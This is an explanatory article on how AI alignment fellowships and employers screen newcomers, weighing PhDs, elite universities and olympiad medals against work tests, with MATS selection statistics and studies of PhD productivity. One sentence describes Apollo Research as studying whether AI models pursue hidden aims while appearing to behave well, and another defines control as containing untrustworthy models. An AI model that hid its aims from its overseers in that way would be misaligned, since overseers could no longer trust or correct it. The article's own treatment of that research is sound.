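# Degrees, elite affiliations and olympiad results as signs of alignment research potential

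## How newcomers are screened, and what a credential can show

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect and contain systems that don't. Their work includes interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network), control (preventing a possibly untrustworthy model from doing harm), and agent foundations, which is closer to mathematics and philosophy than to engineering.

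Programmes that bring people into the field often have to choose among newcomers, meaning applicants with little or no published research. An application shows very little of their research ability, because much of research consists of choosing a question worth months of work and noticing when an experiment has given a misleading answer. So selectors look at credentials, which are facts about a person that they take as a sign of ability without looking at the person's work. The four most common are a PhD, a degree from a well-known university, a job at a top company, and a good result in a competition such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), both yearly contests for school pupils.

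### Two thousand applicants, about 120 places

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for a research project of 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. It has published much of its selection data online. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 878 completed applications for cohort 7.0, 1,454 for 8.0, 1,296 for 9.0 and 2,210 for 10.0, which ran in summer 2026. In summer 2022, the first round with open applications, MATS accepted 33% of applicants. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage.

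MATS first reviewed applications centrally for Cohort 10.0. Before that, each "stream" (one or more mentors with a shared research agenda) reviewed its own. The counts below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, with seven duplicates removed.

| Point reached in cohort 10.0 | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed Stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% |
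| Reached Stage 3 | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one stream tested, interviewed or ranked them | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The yearly rates use different denominators, so the 5.7% probably isn't good evidence that screening loosened after 2025.

In Stage 1, applicants filled out a form describing their background, experience and motivation, and picked research tracks, such as empirical work, theory or policy. A large language model then removed those who clearly fell below a minimum bar. MATS told applicants that most people finished the form in one to two hours.

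Stage 2 cut far deeper. A language model marked each applicant's materials against a rubric, and for the empirical track, by far the largest, MATS combined the marks into a composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical execution mark, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, so mathematics counted for 7% of the total. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the chosen streams. A physicist with top research marks from a distant field could therefore lose a fifth of the maximum score before any mentor read the application. The formula has no separate term for a degree or a university, though a grader who reads about an applicant's background will see both. Roughly the top 600 empirical applicants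 advanced; the 804 in the table include the other tracks.

In Stage 3, the remaining applicants applied to particular streams. Mentors read the applications, often held interviews or set work tests (tasks that resemble the job, which the selector marks), and ranked the people they wanted. They looked for quite different things. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, one agent foundations mentor describes a good fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, while a control stream asks for solid Python.

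None of this automatically excludes applicants without a credential before anyone reads the rest of their application. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, a paid programme for outside researchers that began in September 2026, requires no specific academic credentials, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), although it requires letters of reference. For its Winter 2027 round, MATS added a 20-minute reasoning test to the general application. Empirical applicants who pass that stage sit one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before they apply to streams. But somebody still has to decide who advances, and a mentor with many similar applications still sees where each person studied and worked.

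### Selection, training and resources

If people with a certain credential go on to produce more research, that could happen in three quite different ways.

People with strong credentials may have stronger research records for three reasons. Universities, olympiads and employers select people who are already able, and the credential records the result. People also learn to do research during a PhD, or to solve hard problems while preparing for a contest. Finally, the money, assistants and well-connected supervisors at a famous department help the people who work there publish more.

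All of these can operate at once, so they are hard to separate. *Human capital, gender, institutional environment and research funding*, a study of German psychologists, explains that high-status universities offer better training, peers and mentors but presumably also choose people who were already productive, so a gap in output between universities doesn't show whether the university itself made a difference. In computer science, Way and colleagues found in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) that researchers who trained at or joined top-ranked departments published more from the start of their faculty careers. The output of faculty at prestigious departments also tended to grow faster afterwards. Faculty at top departments moved into leadership roles more quickly, which Way and colleagues took as a sign that the departments helped them as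 well as selecting them.

Some direct evidence points to resources. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues (2022) matched pairs of mid-career researchers, one of whom moved to a place with more funded labour (people paid to work in the group) and the other to a place with less. The extra labour, which makes groups larger, accounted for the link between a prestigious institution and higher productivity. Contacts also seem to matter. In *Birth of prominent scientists*, new scientists whose first co-author was a highly productive "star" later published about 27% more articles a year, and those who started with the leader of a top research group published about 38% more. These figures come from regressions, and stars can choose whom they work with, so some of the 27% may again be due to selection.

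The distinction matters to a selector because admitting someone means moving them. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Groysberg, Lee and Nanda followed star security analysts who changed employers. The analysts' performance dropped immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was worst for those who moved to weaker firms or went alone, while those who moved to better firms or brought colleagues showed no significant decline. Part of what had looked like personal ability therefore depended on the firm. Analysts are not scientists, and an established star has more to lose in a move than a newcomer does, so the size of the effect may not carry over to new researchers, though the mechanism plausibly does.

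If a credential predicts output because of resources, it should lose much of its value in a fellowship, which gives every fellow a mentor, a stipend and computing time, including fellows who never had them before. If it predicts output because of training, the benefit depends on how well the skills match the new work. Five years of running machine-learning experiments transfer to empirical alignment work better than five years in an archive. Ability that an earlier institution selected for transfers best. But the institution may have selected for something else, such as exam performance at eighteen, and a selector who can test the relevant ability directly has less need of the credential.

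### Correlation, AUC and what they mean for one applicant

Predictive validity is how closely a measure taken at selection tracks later performance. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, written r, or ρ when they correlate rank orders. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in the outcome that the measure accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%. The percentage makes the same relationship sound much weaker, so a more concrete translation helps.

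Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, supplied one. Take two measures that jointly follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation r. Someone in the top half on the predictor is then in the top half on the outcome with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The same expression gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who scores higher on the predictor also scores higher on the outcome.

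The formula can be derived by treating the outcome as a weighted sum of the predictor and independent noise, then plotting everybody with the predictor on one axis and the noise on the other, both on the same scale. The points form a round cloud, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. People in the top half on the predictor fill one half of the plane, and people in the top half on the outcome fill another, tilted from the first by the angle whose cosine is r. The two halves overlap in a wedge, which contains a share 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of the people in the top half on the predictor. This share is one half when r = 0, because the tilt is a right angle, and rises to one when r = 1, because the halves coincide.

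Wuensch's teaching note *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (2015) tabulates the chance that, of two people, the one who scores higher on the predictor also scores higher on the outcome. The chance is 53% for a correlation of 0.1, 60% for 0.3 and 67% for 0.5. The heights of fathers and sons in data from 1896 correlate at 0.40, so if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. With a correlation of 0.3, a selector who keeps only the top half on the predictor turns away 40% of the people who would have finished in the top half on the outcome.

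These percentages illustrate the size of a correlation but don't predict results for a given programme. People either have a PhD or don't, so it doesn't follow a bell curve, and MATS takes the top 6%, not the top half.

When the outcome is yes or no, researchers often use AUC instead. It is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* tests how well the composite score predicted whether any stream would later rank an applicant. The AUC was 0.82 across all empirical applicants, but 0.68 among those who had reached Stage 3. Much of the higher figure is circular, because MATS had used the composite to decide who reached Stage 3, and the applicants it screened out could not be ranked.

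Some of the fall is also due to range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a study includes only people who have already passed a selection and so resemble one another. This problem is widespread in research on credentials. For example, we can learn little about the value of a PhD from a study of professors, since nearly all of them have one.

Both AUCs also measure how well mentors' choices could be predicted, not how well the people they chose went on to perform. MATS (2026) found that application features explained only a modest part of the variation in the scores mentors later gave fellows.

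The last term is incremental validity, which is how much a measure improves a prediction that already uses other measures. An olympiad medal might correlate with research output and still not improve the predictions of a selector who already has the applicant's marks on a hard mathematics test.

### What "research output" can mean

A credential's correlation with research success also depends on how success is measured, and most studies count papers or citations. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* reports that, in six scientific and technical fields, researchers at elite institutions published 8.5% more papers over their first 15 years than researchers elsewhere (21.8 against 20.1) and received 62.1% more citations. Someone could therefore use the same group of researchers to argue that elite institutions hardly matter or that they matter a lot,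 depending on the measure chosen.

Another problem with citations is that a famous name attracts them. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* summarises earlier work finding that papers from prestigious institutions are more likely to be accepted when reviewers can see who wrote them, and that faculty at such places receive more citations and awards. Where that happens, the outcome partly measures the credential itself, so the correlation between credential and outcome comes out too high. Prizes have the same weakness, and they are also rare and slow to arrive.

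Publication counts also depend on how long people have had to publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 26 of 42 fellows from cohort 6.0 had a publication, compared with 12 of 87 from cohort 9.0, but cohort 6.0 had had about two years to publish and cohort 9.0 about six months.

A mentor who has watched a newcomer work can judge them sooner. MATS mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and MATS averages the four scores into one mentor evaluation on a scale of about 1 to 10. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor explains 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow gives them higher scores on everything. The evaluation is therefore best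 read as one person's overall impression.

None of these measures is the same as useful alignment research. A paper can be cited hundreds of times by people building more capable systems without reducing risk, while a negative result that changes a safety team's plans may never be published. Mentors can judge usefulness better, but a mentor who mainly wants fast experiments will rate a fast fellow highly, even if the fellow couldn't say which experiments matter for safety.

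## Three views on how much credentials should count

People who select alignment researchers disagree about how much a degree or a famous employer should count. Some would give credentials a lot of weight, while others would ignore them and judge only an applicant's work. A third group treats a credential as weak evidence that might matter for certain roles or settle a choice between two similar applicants.

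### The case for giving credentials a lot of weight

A selector can read an applicant's education and employment history in a few seconds, whereas a research write-up might take half an hour to read properly. If all 2,203 applicants to MATS cohort 10.0 had sent one, reading them would have taken about 1,100 hours.

Credentials are also hard to fake. A university can confirm whether it awarded a degree, and the IMO publishes its results. Inventing five years of doctoral research is much harder than getting help with a take-home task.

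The best argument for credentials is probably that they condense years of other people's judgement. An admissions committee picked the PhD student from a pool of applicants, a supervisor watched them work, and examiners read the thesis. According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, a PhD takes four to six years and involves long periods of working alone with very little supervision. 80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit is probably practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda. An afternoon-long work test can't show whether someone can do this.

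80,000 Hours comes close to this view for one role, the research lead, who proposes projects, manages a team and sets its direction. It says that the vast majority of research leads have a PhD, and that having one, or being the sort of person who could get one, helps show that an applicant is a good fit. But it also says that most jobs don't need a PhD. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, an advice post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that degrees do act as credentials, especially for competitive positions, though impressive papers can serve the same purpose.

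The claim about research leads is weaker evidence than it looks. 80,000 Hours gives no figure, parts of its guide date from 2022 and 2023, and it notes that some of these roles require a PhD. If employers appoint only people with PhDs, research leads will have PhDs whether or not the degree makes anyone better at the job.

A bad choice also does more harm when few people can supervise. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and mentors MATS fellows, describes his arrangement in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* (2025). About eight people reach his 12-week research phase, where they work in pairs, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours in total. One poor choice takes up one of those few places and leaves somebody else with a weak partner. Nanda doesn't conclude that he should rely on credentials, but a selector in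 his position has a reason to prefer a safe choice.

### What hiring managers told MATS

In the fourth quarter of 2025, MATS investigated what organisations need and what stops them hiring. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews covered technical safety, and a smaller number covered governance.

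Interviewees described a field with many talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, so an organisation can have money and still be unable to grow. Some larger organisations had room for more people but were held back by internal rules about headcount. Organisations that can't spare time for training become extremely selective and hire people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own agenda.

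This supports the point about the damage mistakes can do, but the interviewees didn't conclude that credentials deserve more weight. The strongest hiring signal was having worked with the candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation, which MATS reports is much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. But the employer has to know the referee's standards. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, in a complaint MATS quotes, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Organisations wanted evaluations from AI safety researchers they knew, covering speed, communication, independence and research taste (the ability to pick promising directions and decide what to prioritise).

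That doesn't help much with newcomers, who have no former colleagues in alignment to vouch for them. They can get a reference from someone in the field by joining a fellowship, and MATS says this is why fellowships matter so much as a route into jobs. But the fellowship has to choose among people who don't yet have such a reference. MATS does contact applicants' referees at a later stage, and sends them its own questions instead of asking for a letter. This should make the answers easier to compare, but it doesn't show how high an unknown professor's standards are.

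Organisations told MATS that even a three-month fellowship project often doesn't distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. This supports the argument for the PhD, which gives a supervisor years to tell the difference. Some organisations instead wanted trials of about four weeks, used only to decide whom to hire. These would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

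The interviewees also distinguished two kinds of technical job at the leading AI companies. Researchers explore new safety ideas, while implementation engineers put those ideas into products, which might mean reducing harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies fill implementation jobs largely with their own engineers, because they already know the systems. A newcomer therefore has a poor chance at such a job, even with an excellent degree or work test. For these jobs, years at a top company are both a sign of ability and a way to learn the relevant skills.

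Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical execution within two to five years. They said that senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice and correct badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept what the tool gives them. Current demand is strongest for what MATS calls "iterators", researchers who run experiments quickly within an established agenda. But a majority of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years. If they are right, evidence of research taste, which is harder to judge from a CV, will become more valuable, and credentials that mainly signal fast and accurate coding will become less so.

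MATS describes the study as a synthesis of interview impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations itself and gives no counts for most of these opinions. The interviews show what employers trust, but not whether people hired on a colleague's word go on to do better research than people hired for their publications. MATS also has an interest in the result, because it runs a fellowship that supplies the kind of reference the interviewees preferred. When a reader asked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't expressly assessed them, though they seemed directionally correct.

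### The case for ignoring credentials and judging work

Nanda selects applicants mainly through a long work test. They spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then send him a write-up. They may take up to two more hours to write a summary. He learns something new from an ideal application, in which the applicant has a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. He also looks for technical skill, scepticism and good choices about what to work on.

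About 32 applicants then enter a five-week paid online phase, which ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda picks the final eight or so largely based on how they do in the sprint. By that point he has seen two substantial samples of each person's research, one done alone and one with a partner.

Nanda says he wants "the most promising people, not those who look best on paper". Five of his eight fellows in MATS cohort 8.0 started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability, and he reports that they did very well. His past fellows include professors and startup founders as well as undergraduates who were new to the subject. However, experience in a subfield isn't a credential in the sense used here, and Nanda doesn't say how many of the five had a PhD or came from a well-known university. He also calls the process "super noisy", and nobody knows how the applicants he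 rejected would have done.

Alignment may also be too young a field for ordinary credentials to suit it. When 80,000 Hours wrote its guide, it thought there probably weren't any university courses in AI safety yet. A degree in physics or computer science shows success in another subject, and a selector has to guess how much of it will transfer. This argument is getting weaker. MATS now suggests a master's or PhD in AI safety under a strong supervisor as one way to gain research experience, alongside other programmes and self-directed projects.

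Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states the principle most plainly. It says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that it cares about "what you can do, not where you learned to do it". It asks applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CV. It also says that plenty of its best people never went to college, and that all of its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author.

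Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models pursue hidden aims while appearing to behave well, similarly says it requires no formal background or industry experience and welcomes self-taught candidates. It states this policy in *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* and in an earlier advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*. Applicants do a take-home test of about two and a half hours, followed by three technical interviews that closely resemble the job. Apollo doesn't use general coding puzzles.

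Some successful researchers have no degree, so a strict PhD requirement would have excluded useful people. A PhD may still help predict success, since people without one could succeed less often than people with one, even if they include some of the best researchers in the field.

### The case for treating credentials as weak evidence

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a position in between. Its job advertisement *Control Red Team*, with a deadline of 30 September 2026, lists essential skills, such as designing and running machine-learning experiments on frontier models. Among "highly desirable" qualities, it gives olympiad-level results as one example of broad mathematical, scientific or analytic ability, but AISI says it is "less interested in credentials as such". It welcomes a computer science degree or a first-author conference paper, but requires neither and won't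 accept either in place of the essential skills.

The distinction is a little odd, since an olympiad medal is as much a credential as a degree. Perhaps AISI thinks a medal is more direct evidence of ability. The distinction also groups published papers with degrees, although a selector can read a paper and judge it. For another post, *Research Scientist*, AISI required evidence of research excellence, which could be a peer-reviewed publication, a technical report or an equivalent output. So even a single employer may want different evidence for different roles.

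80,000 Hours also varies its advice by role. It calls a PhD practically the default for becoming a research lead, though a contributor can move up without one. For people who want to contribute to empirical research, it often prefers a job in software or machine-learning engineering.

For theoretical work, 80,000 Hours suggests that people ask whether they could have got into a top-10 PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had aimed for it throughout their undergraduate years. Someone who never applied can pass this test, so it treats admission as a sign of ability rather than a measure of training. For machine learning, 80,000 Hours says that a top-20 programme probably expects something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author conference paper. An applicant who got into such a programme already has research that a selector could read, so the credential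 may save time without adding much information.

Weak evidence can still be useful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10% of applicants would do well, and that a certain credential is twice as common among them as among the rest. An applicant with the credential then has about an 18% chance of doing well. Suppose also that a good result on a work test is nine times as common among those who would do well. A good result alone gives a 50% chance, and adding the credential raises it to about 67%, provided that the credential and the test result are independent both among applicants who would do well and among those who wouldn't.

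With these numbers, it makes sense to use the credential to choose between two people who both did well on the test, but much less sense to drop everyone without it before the test, which is far more informative. Someone who weighs credentials heavily must think that the factor of two is too low, that work tests are much less informative than these numbers assume, or that testing costs too much. Someone who ignores them must think that the factor is close to one, or that the test already picks up whatever the credential shows.

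### What organisations ask for and whom they hire

Most published hiring policies, like that of OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, put little emphasis on formal requirements. METR, which measures what AI systems can do autonomously, uses some combination of a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. It pays for the tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions, and its *Careers* page doesn't mention degrees. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, asks for a deep interest in AI safety and good communication, plus experience with machine learning and software engineering for technical roles. FAR.AI, another alignment research organisation, says in *Research Scientist* that it is excited by unconventional backgrounds and that applicants may have a PhD or several years of research experience.

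80,000 Hours quotes Google DeepMind's safety team as saying it would probably interview a research engineer candidate who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. This standard is based on the candidate's work rather than their education, though the quote is several years old.

An employer that doesn't mention degrees may still consider them, and some of what it asks for may favour people who have one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that does theoretical research, was open to hiring people with no research background as of 2023, according to 80,000 Hours. It looked for creativity, experience with proofs or algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and a lot of prior thought about alignment. For summer 2026 it wanted MATS fellows with a strong mathematical background, which most people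 get by taking a degree.

Anthropic hires many people without PhDs and many from outside machine learning. According to its careers page, about half of its technical staff have PhDs and about half had no previous experience in the field.

But we can't tell from the figure for PhDs whether the degree helped anyone get in, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of its applicants had one. If half did, people with and without PhDs succeeded at the same rate. If only a quarter did, people with PhDs were three times as likely to succeed. Even that wouldn't show that interviewers favoured the degree, since people with PhDs might have done better in the interviews.

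In a job advertisement, Anthropic requires at least a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience", so an applicant without a degree can still meet the requirement. It doesn't apply its education requirement for full-time roles to its Fellows Program.

### Where the views part

Four questions separate people who hold these views, and evidence could change their minds on each.

1. **Does each credential predict research output?** A PhD involves years of research, a university's name may reflect an admissions decision made at eighteen, and an olympiad tests short problems that have known answers. A selector could reasonably trust one of these and discount another.
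2. **Does it still predict among people who apply to alignment programmes?** Range restriction could weaken the link, because applicants have already selected themselves for interest and often for technical skill.
3. **Does it add anything to a work test?** If a credential shows something that a short test can't, such as persistence over several years, even a selector who has read the work should give it some weight.
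4. **What does a gate lose?** The answer depends on how many able applicants lack the credential, and on how much it would cost to look at their work.

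## Does a PhD predict research output?

A selector can learn from a PhD that a university judged the person good enough to admit, that they had several years of research training, and that they finished a body of work. The work is usually public, as a thesis, some papers and, in machine learning, often code. If the selector reads it, the degree matters only if it adds information beyond the work itself. A selector with no time to read has to judge the work by the degree, so it matters how reliable that judgment is.

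A direct test would follow similar people with and without PhDs into the same research jobs and compare what they produced. Most researchers have instead studied education in ordinary jobs, where few people have a doctorate, or compared output only among PhD graduates.

### Years of education in ordinary jobs

Personnel psychologists have pooled decades of studies on how well information about job applicants predicts their later performance. Years of education correlate at only about 0.10 with job performance. By Dunlap's formula, this means the more educated of two people in the same job performs better about 53% of the time. The correlation with performance in job training is 0.20, which gives about 56%.

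The figures are low partly because people tend to apply for jobs that suit their education, so applicants for the same job have similar schooling. Education and mental ability correlate at about 0.55 in the general population, but applicants for a typical semi-skilled manual job might all have between 9 and 12 years of schooling. Among them, a correlation of 0.10 means that those with 12 years do slightly better on average than those with 9.

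The pooled figure for years of education is a poor guide to doctorates. PhD students spend years doing research, which is the job in question, whereas extra years of secondary school don't teach anyone to repair a motor. The figure also treats all years alike, so a year of medieval history counts as much as a year of machine learning. But the sorting probably does apply to PhDs, because people who apply to an alignment programme without one are unlikely to resemble the average person without one. Many have found another way into research.

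### How much PhD graduates publish

*The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics* (Conley and Onder, 2014) measures the publications of people who earned economics PhDs from North American programmes between 1986 and 2000. The sample was 14,300 graduates of 154 institutions, according to The Economist's article on the study, *The productivity of PhDs* (2014). Conley and Onder weighted papers by journal, so that an article in the *American Economic Review* (AER), a leading economics journal, counted as one.

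Conley and Onder found that six years after the degree, the median graduate of the top ten departments had fewer than 0.03 AER-equivalent papers. An earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Academic economics is more winner-take-all than you might think* (2013), gives 0.04 for the median Harvard graduate. At most departments the median was zero, according to a passage reproduced in Sundstrom's *Surprisingly high non-success?* (2014). The top of each class did much better. Still, in a passage quoted in Niepelt's *Research Productivity of Economics PhDs*, Conley and Onder say that only the top 10–20% of a typical class are likely to build a record that might earn tenure at a medium-level research university. An economics graduate picked at random would have perhaps a one in seven chance of being such a researcher.

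Lack of ability is only one possible explanation for these numbers. The journal weights give a couple of papers in minor journals a score close to zero. The Economist also pointed out, in a passage reprinted in Contabilidade Financeira's *produtividade dos phds em economia* (2014), that many graduates take jobs that don't reward publishing, such as writing policy analysis for a government. According to the same passage, the United States produced more than 100,000 doctorates between 2005 and 2009 but only 16,000 new professorships.

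Luck also affects how much graduates publish. *Are all High-Skilled Cohorts Created Equal?* (Conley, Önder and Torgler, 2012) followed 9,368 economics graduates and found that those who looked for academic jobs in good years published more afterwards. Presumably they weren't better researchers than those who graduated into a slump.

Conley and Onder counted only people with PhDs, so their figures can't show whether a PhD predicts output. Hardly anybody outside the profession publishes in economics journals, so even a 15% success rate would separate PhD graduates sharply from the general public. The gap between PhD graduates and other people who already do research could be far smaller. The figures do show that output varies widely among people with the same degree from the same department, from no publications to a tenurable record.

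Conley and Onder suggest that hiring committees should weigh a candidate's class rank as well as the department. But the two ranked graduates by what each had published six years after the degree, which a committee hiring new graduates can't know.

### What predicts success within a PhD

Athey, Katz and colleagues (2007), in *What Does Performance in Graduate School Predict?*, used measures that would be available to a committee. They collected records on 1,029 students who entered the economics programmes at Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Chicago in the 1990s, and looked at where they got their first jobs.

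Athey and colleagues found that first-year grades in the core theory courses predicted job placement. Students 20 percentile points higher in both microeconomics and macroeconomics were 9.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at a top-20 department, which about 20% of all students did. The admissions committee's ranking of the students didn't significantly predict placement, even on its own. A master's degree earned before the PhD didn't either, once they took grades into account. Grades, test scores and background together explained only 6% of the variation in the rank of students' first jobs.

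The admissions ranking's failure to predict placement is only weak evidence against the ranking. Students ranked 30 places higher at admission got first-year grades about 7 percentile points higher. If 20 percentile points in grades correspond to 9.5 percentage points in placement, 7 correspond to about 3.3, a difference that a sample of fewer than 500 students could easily miss. So the committees may have detected real differences between applicants that mattered less at each later stage. Placement is also another committee's judgement of a new researcher, and Athey and colleagues didn't count the students' later publications.

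Results from medicine are more discouraging. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) studied programmes that train doctors to do research and award both a medical degree and a PhD. Its national data covered 4,659 alumni of 80 programmes, who reported in 2015 where they worked and how much of their time they spent on research. A second set covered 593 students at the University of Pennsylvania and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, 70 of whom had left without one or both degrees.

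Brass and colleagues fitted statistical models to 70% of each group and tested them on the other 30%, repeating the split 20 times. The models used undergraduate grades, scores on the medical school admission test (MCAT), the length of any gap after college, and personal details such as age and sex. None of these measures, alone or combined, usefully predicted who would finish within eight years, who would work somewhere that suited the training, or which alumni in such workplaces would spend at least half their time on research. In the two-school data, the measures didn't predict who would drop out or how many papers students would publish during the PhD. Adding the admissions committee's overall score, which took into account essays, references and interviews, didn't improve the predictions.

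Brass and colleagues found that taking a gap didn't predict whether someone would complete one of these programmes, although over 70% of programme directors thought it definitely or probably did. Most students now take a gap, and nearly all of those in a recent survey who had taken one had spent it working in research.

*Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, a study at Vanderbilt University, likewise found that MCAT scores weren't an effective predictor of publications, time to the PhD defence or first independent job. Like the study by Brass and colleagues, it included only admitted students.

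### How much range restriction can explain

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose that output is a weighted sum of the score and independent noise, with a correlation of r among all applicants. Admitting people for high scores shrinks the spread of scores to a fraction u of what it was and leaves the noise alone, so the noise accounts for more of the differences that remain. The correlation among those admitted is

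r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

About 1,800 people a year apply to MD-PhD programmes, and 700 start one. If programmes took the top 39% on a bell-shaped test score, the standard deviation of scores among students would be about 0.55 times that among applicants (u = 0.55), and a correlation of 0.3 among applicants would fall to 0.17 among students. If half the students achieved the outcome being predicted, a correlation of 0.17 would correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.6, below the 0.70 that Brass and colleagues treated as the lowest acceptable value. A measure worth using on applicants could therefore have looked useless in their data.

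Admissions committees don't pick by one score, so someone who gets in with a poor score presumably has some other strength, as Marginal Revolution's *Which students are most likely to complete an economics Ph.d.?* (2006) points out. If a committee lets excellent research experience make up for a weak test, admitted students with weak tests will tend to have excellent experience, and they may do as well as those with strong tests even though both qualities matter. Athey and colleagues suspected that this was why scores on the GRE, the standard test for graduate school, predicted placement so poorly in their sample. They cite Krueger and Wu (2000), who studied everyone who had applied to one top-five economics department, including those it turned down, and found that GRE scores did predict placement.

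Range restriction probably doesn't fully explain Brass and colleagues' findings. Undergraduate grade averages in their national data ranged widely, from 2.09 to 4.00, and comparing only the top and bottom fifths didn't better predict where people ended up working. Average MCAT scores did differ between alumni in suitable and unsuitable workplaces, but the two groups overlapped so much that a score was little help in predicting any one person's outcome. The range of the committee scores may have been more of a problem, as Brass and colleagues acknowledge.

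For someone selecting alignment researchers, this evidence mostly concerns how useful PhD admission is as a signal. An admissions committee may be able to tell strong applicants from weak ones but not predict which of those it admits will do well. Admission could then be a reasonable sign that someone has met a certain standard, but a poor way to choose among the many applicants who have met it.

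### Evidence from machine learning

Much machine-learning research comes from people who haven't finished a doctorate. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey aimed at recently published authors in natural language processing, found that 33% of respondents were PhD students and 2% were master's students or undergraduates. Requiring a completed PhD would have excluded more than a third of respondents. But nearly all of these students were doing PhDs, with supervisors and colleagues to write papers with, so the survey gives little evidence that people commonly publish without any doctoral training. It may undercount people without that training, because it didn't break down the degrees of respondents who worked in industry.

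*Overview & Outlook* (2026), a pay survey by the recruitment firm Burtch Works, found that about 24% of AI professionals have PhDs, about half the share among Anthropic's technical staff. However, most AI professionals probably don't do research. Neither figure measures whether people with PhDs are more productive than people without them.

Outside MATS's own small samples, there seems to be no published comparison of research output between AI researchers with and without doctorates. The data for one may exist. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) studied where PhD students publish, and identified 1,228 of them by matching authors to OpenReview and ORCID profiles and to thesis records. Someone could use the same records to compare authors by degree, but most of the matches came from profiles that people fill in themselves, so an author with no PhD listed may still have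 one.

A raw comparison would also mislead, because PhD graduates have usually had years more practice than other newcomers and ought to produce more at first. A fairer test would compare them with people who had spent the same number of years doing research at a company or non-profit.

### What the title adds to the work

The best argument for valuing a PhD is that it shows a person can finish a long, ill-defined project. Even very able people don't always finish. Only 74% of the students Athey and colleagues followed completed their PhDs, excluding those at MIT, which supplied no data on dropouts. Brass and colleagues couldn't use anything the committee knew to predict who would leave, so completion may provide information that no selector could have had earlier.

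Finishing a PhD could also reflect luck. Brass and colleagues think that a student's publications probably depend more on the mentor and the choice of project than on anything in the application, and the same may be true of finishing. Some of the economists who dropped out had failed their first-year exams, which has little to do with persistence. In machine learning, a student may leave for a research job at a company, and a selector would be wrong to treat that as a failure.

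A thesis or a first-author paper shows most of what a PhD shows about someone's ability to finish a project, and it also shows how good the work was. The students at Pennsylvania and Einstein published an average of 5.4 papers from their PhDs, 2.2 of them as first author, so a selector would usually have had something to read. But Brass and colleagues found that the number of these papers and the standing of the journals didn't help predict whether 255 graduates later worked in suitable places. That study tested career choice, and a good researcher may prefer to treat patients. Counting papers also isn't the same as judging their quality. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a long publication list as proof of a future in research.

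A PhD does provide extra evidence when it is hard to tell who did the work. A paper with six authors doesn't show who had the idea, and an examiner who questioned the student about the thesis was better placed to find out. A selector can do much the same in an interview by asking why the applicant chose one experiment over another and what they would now do differently.

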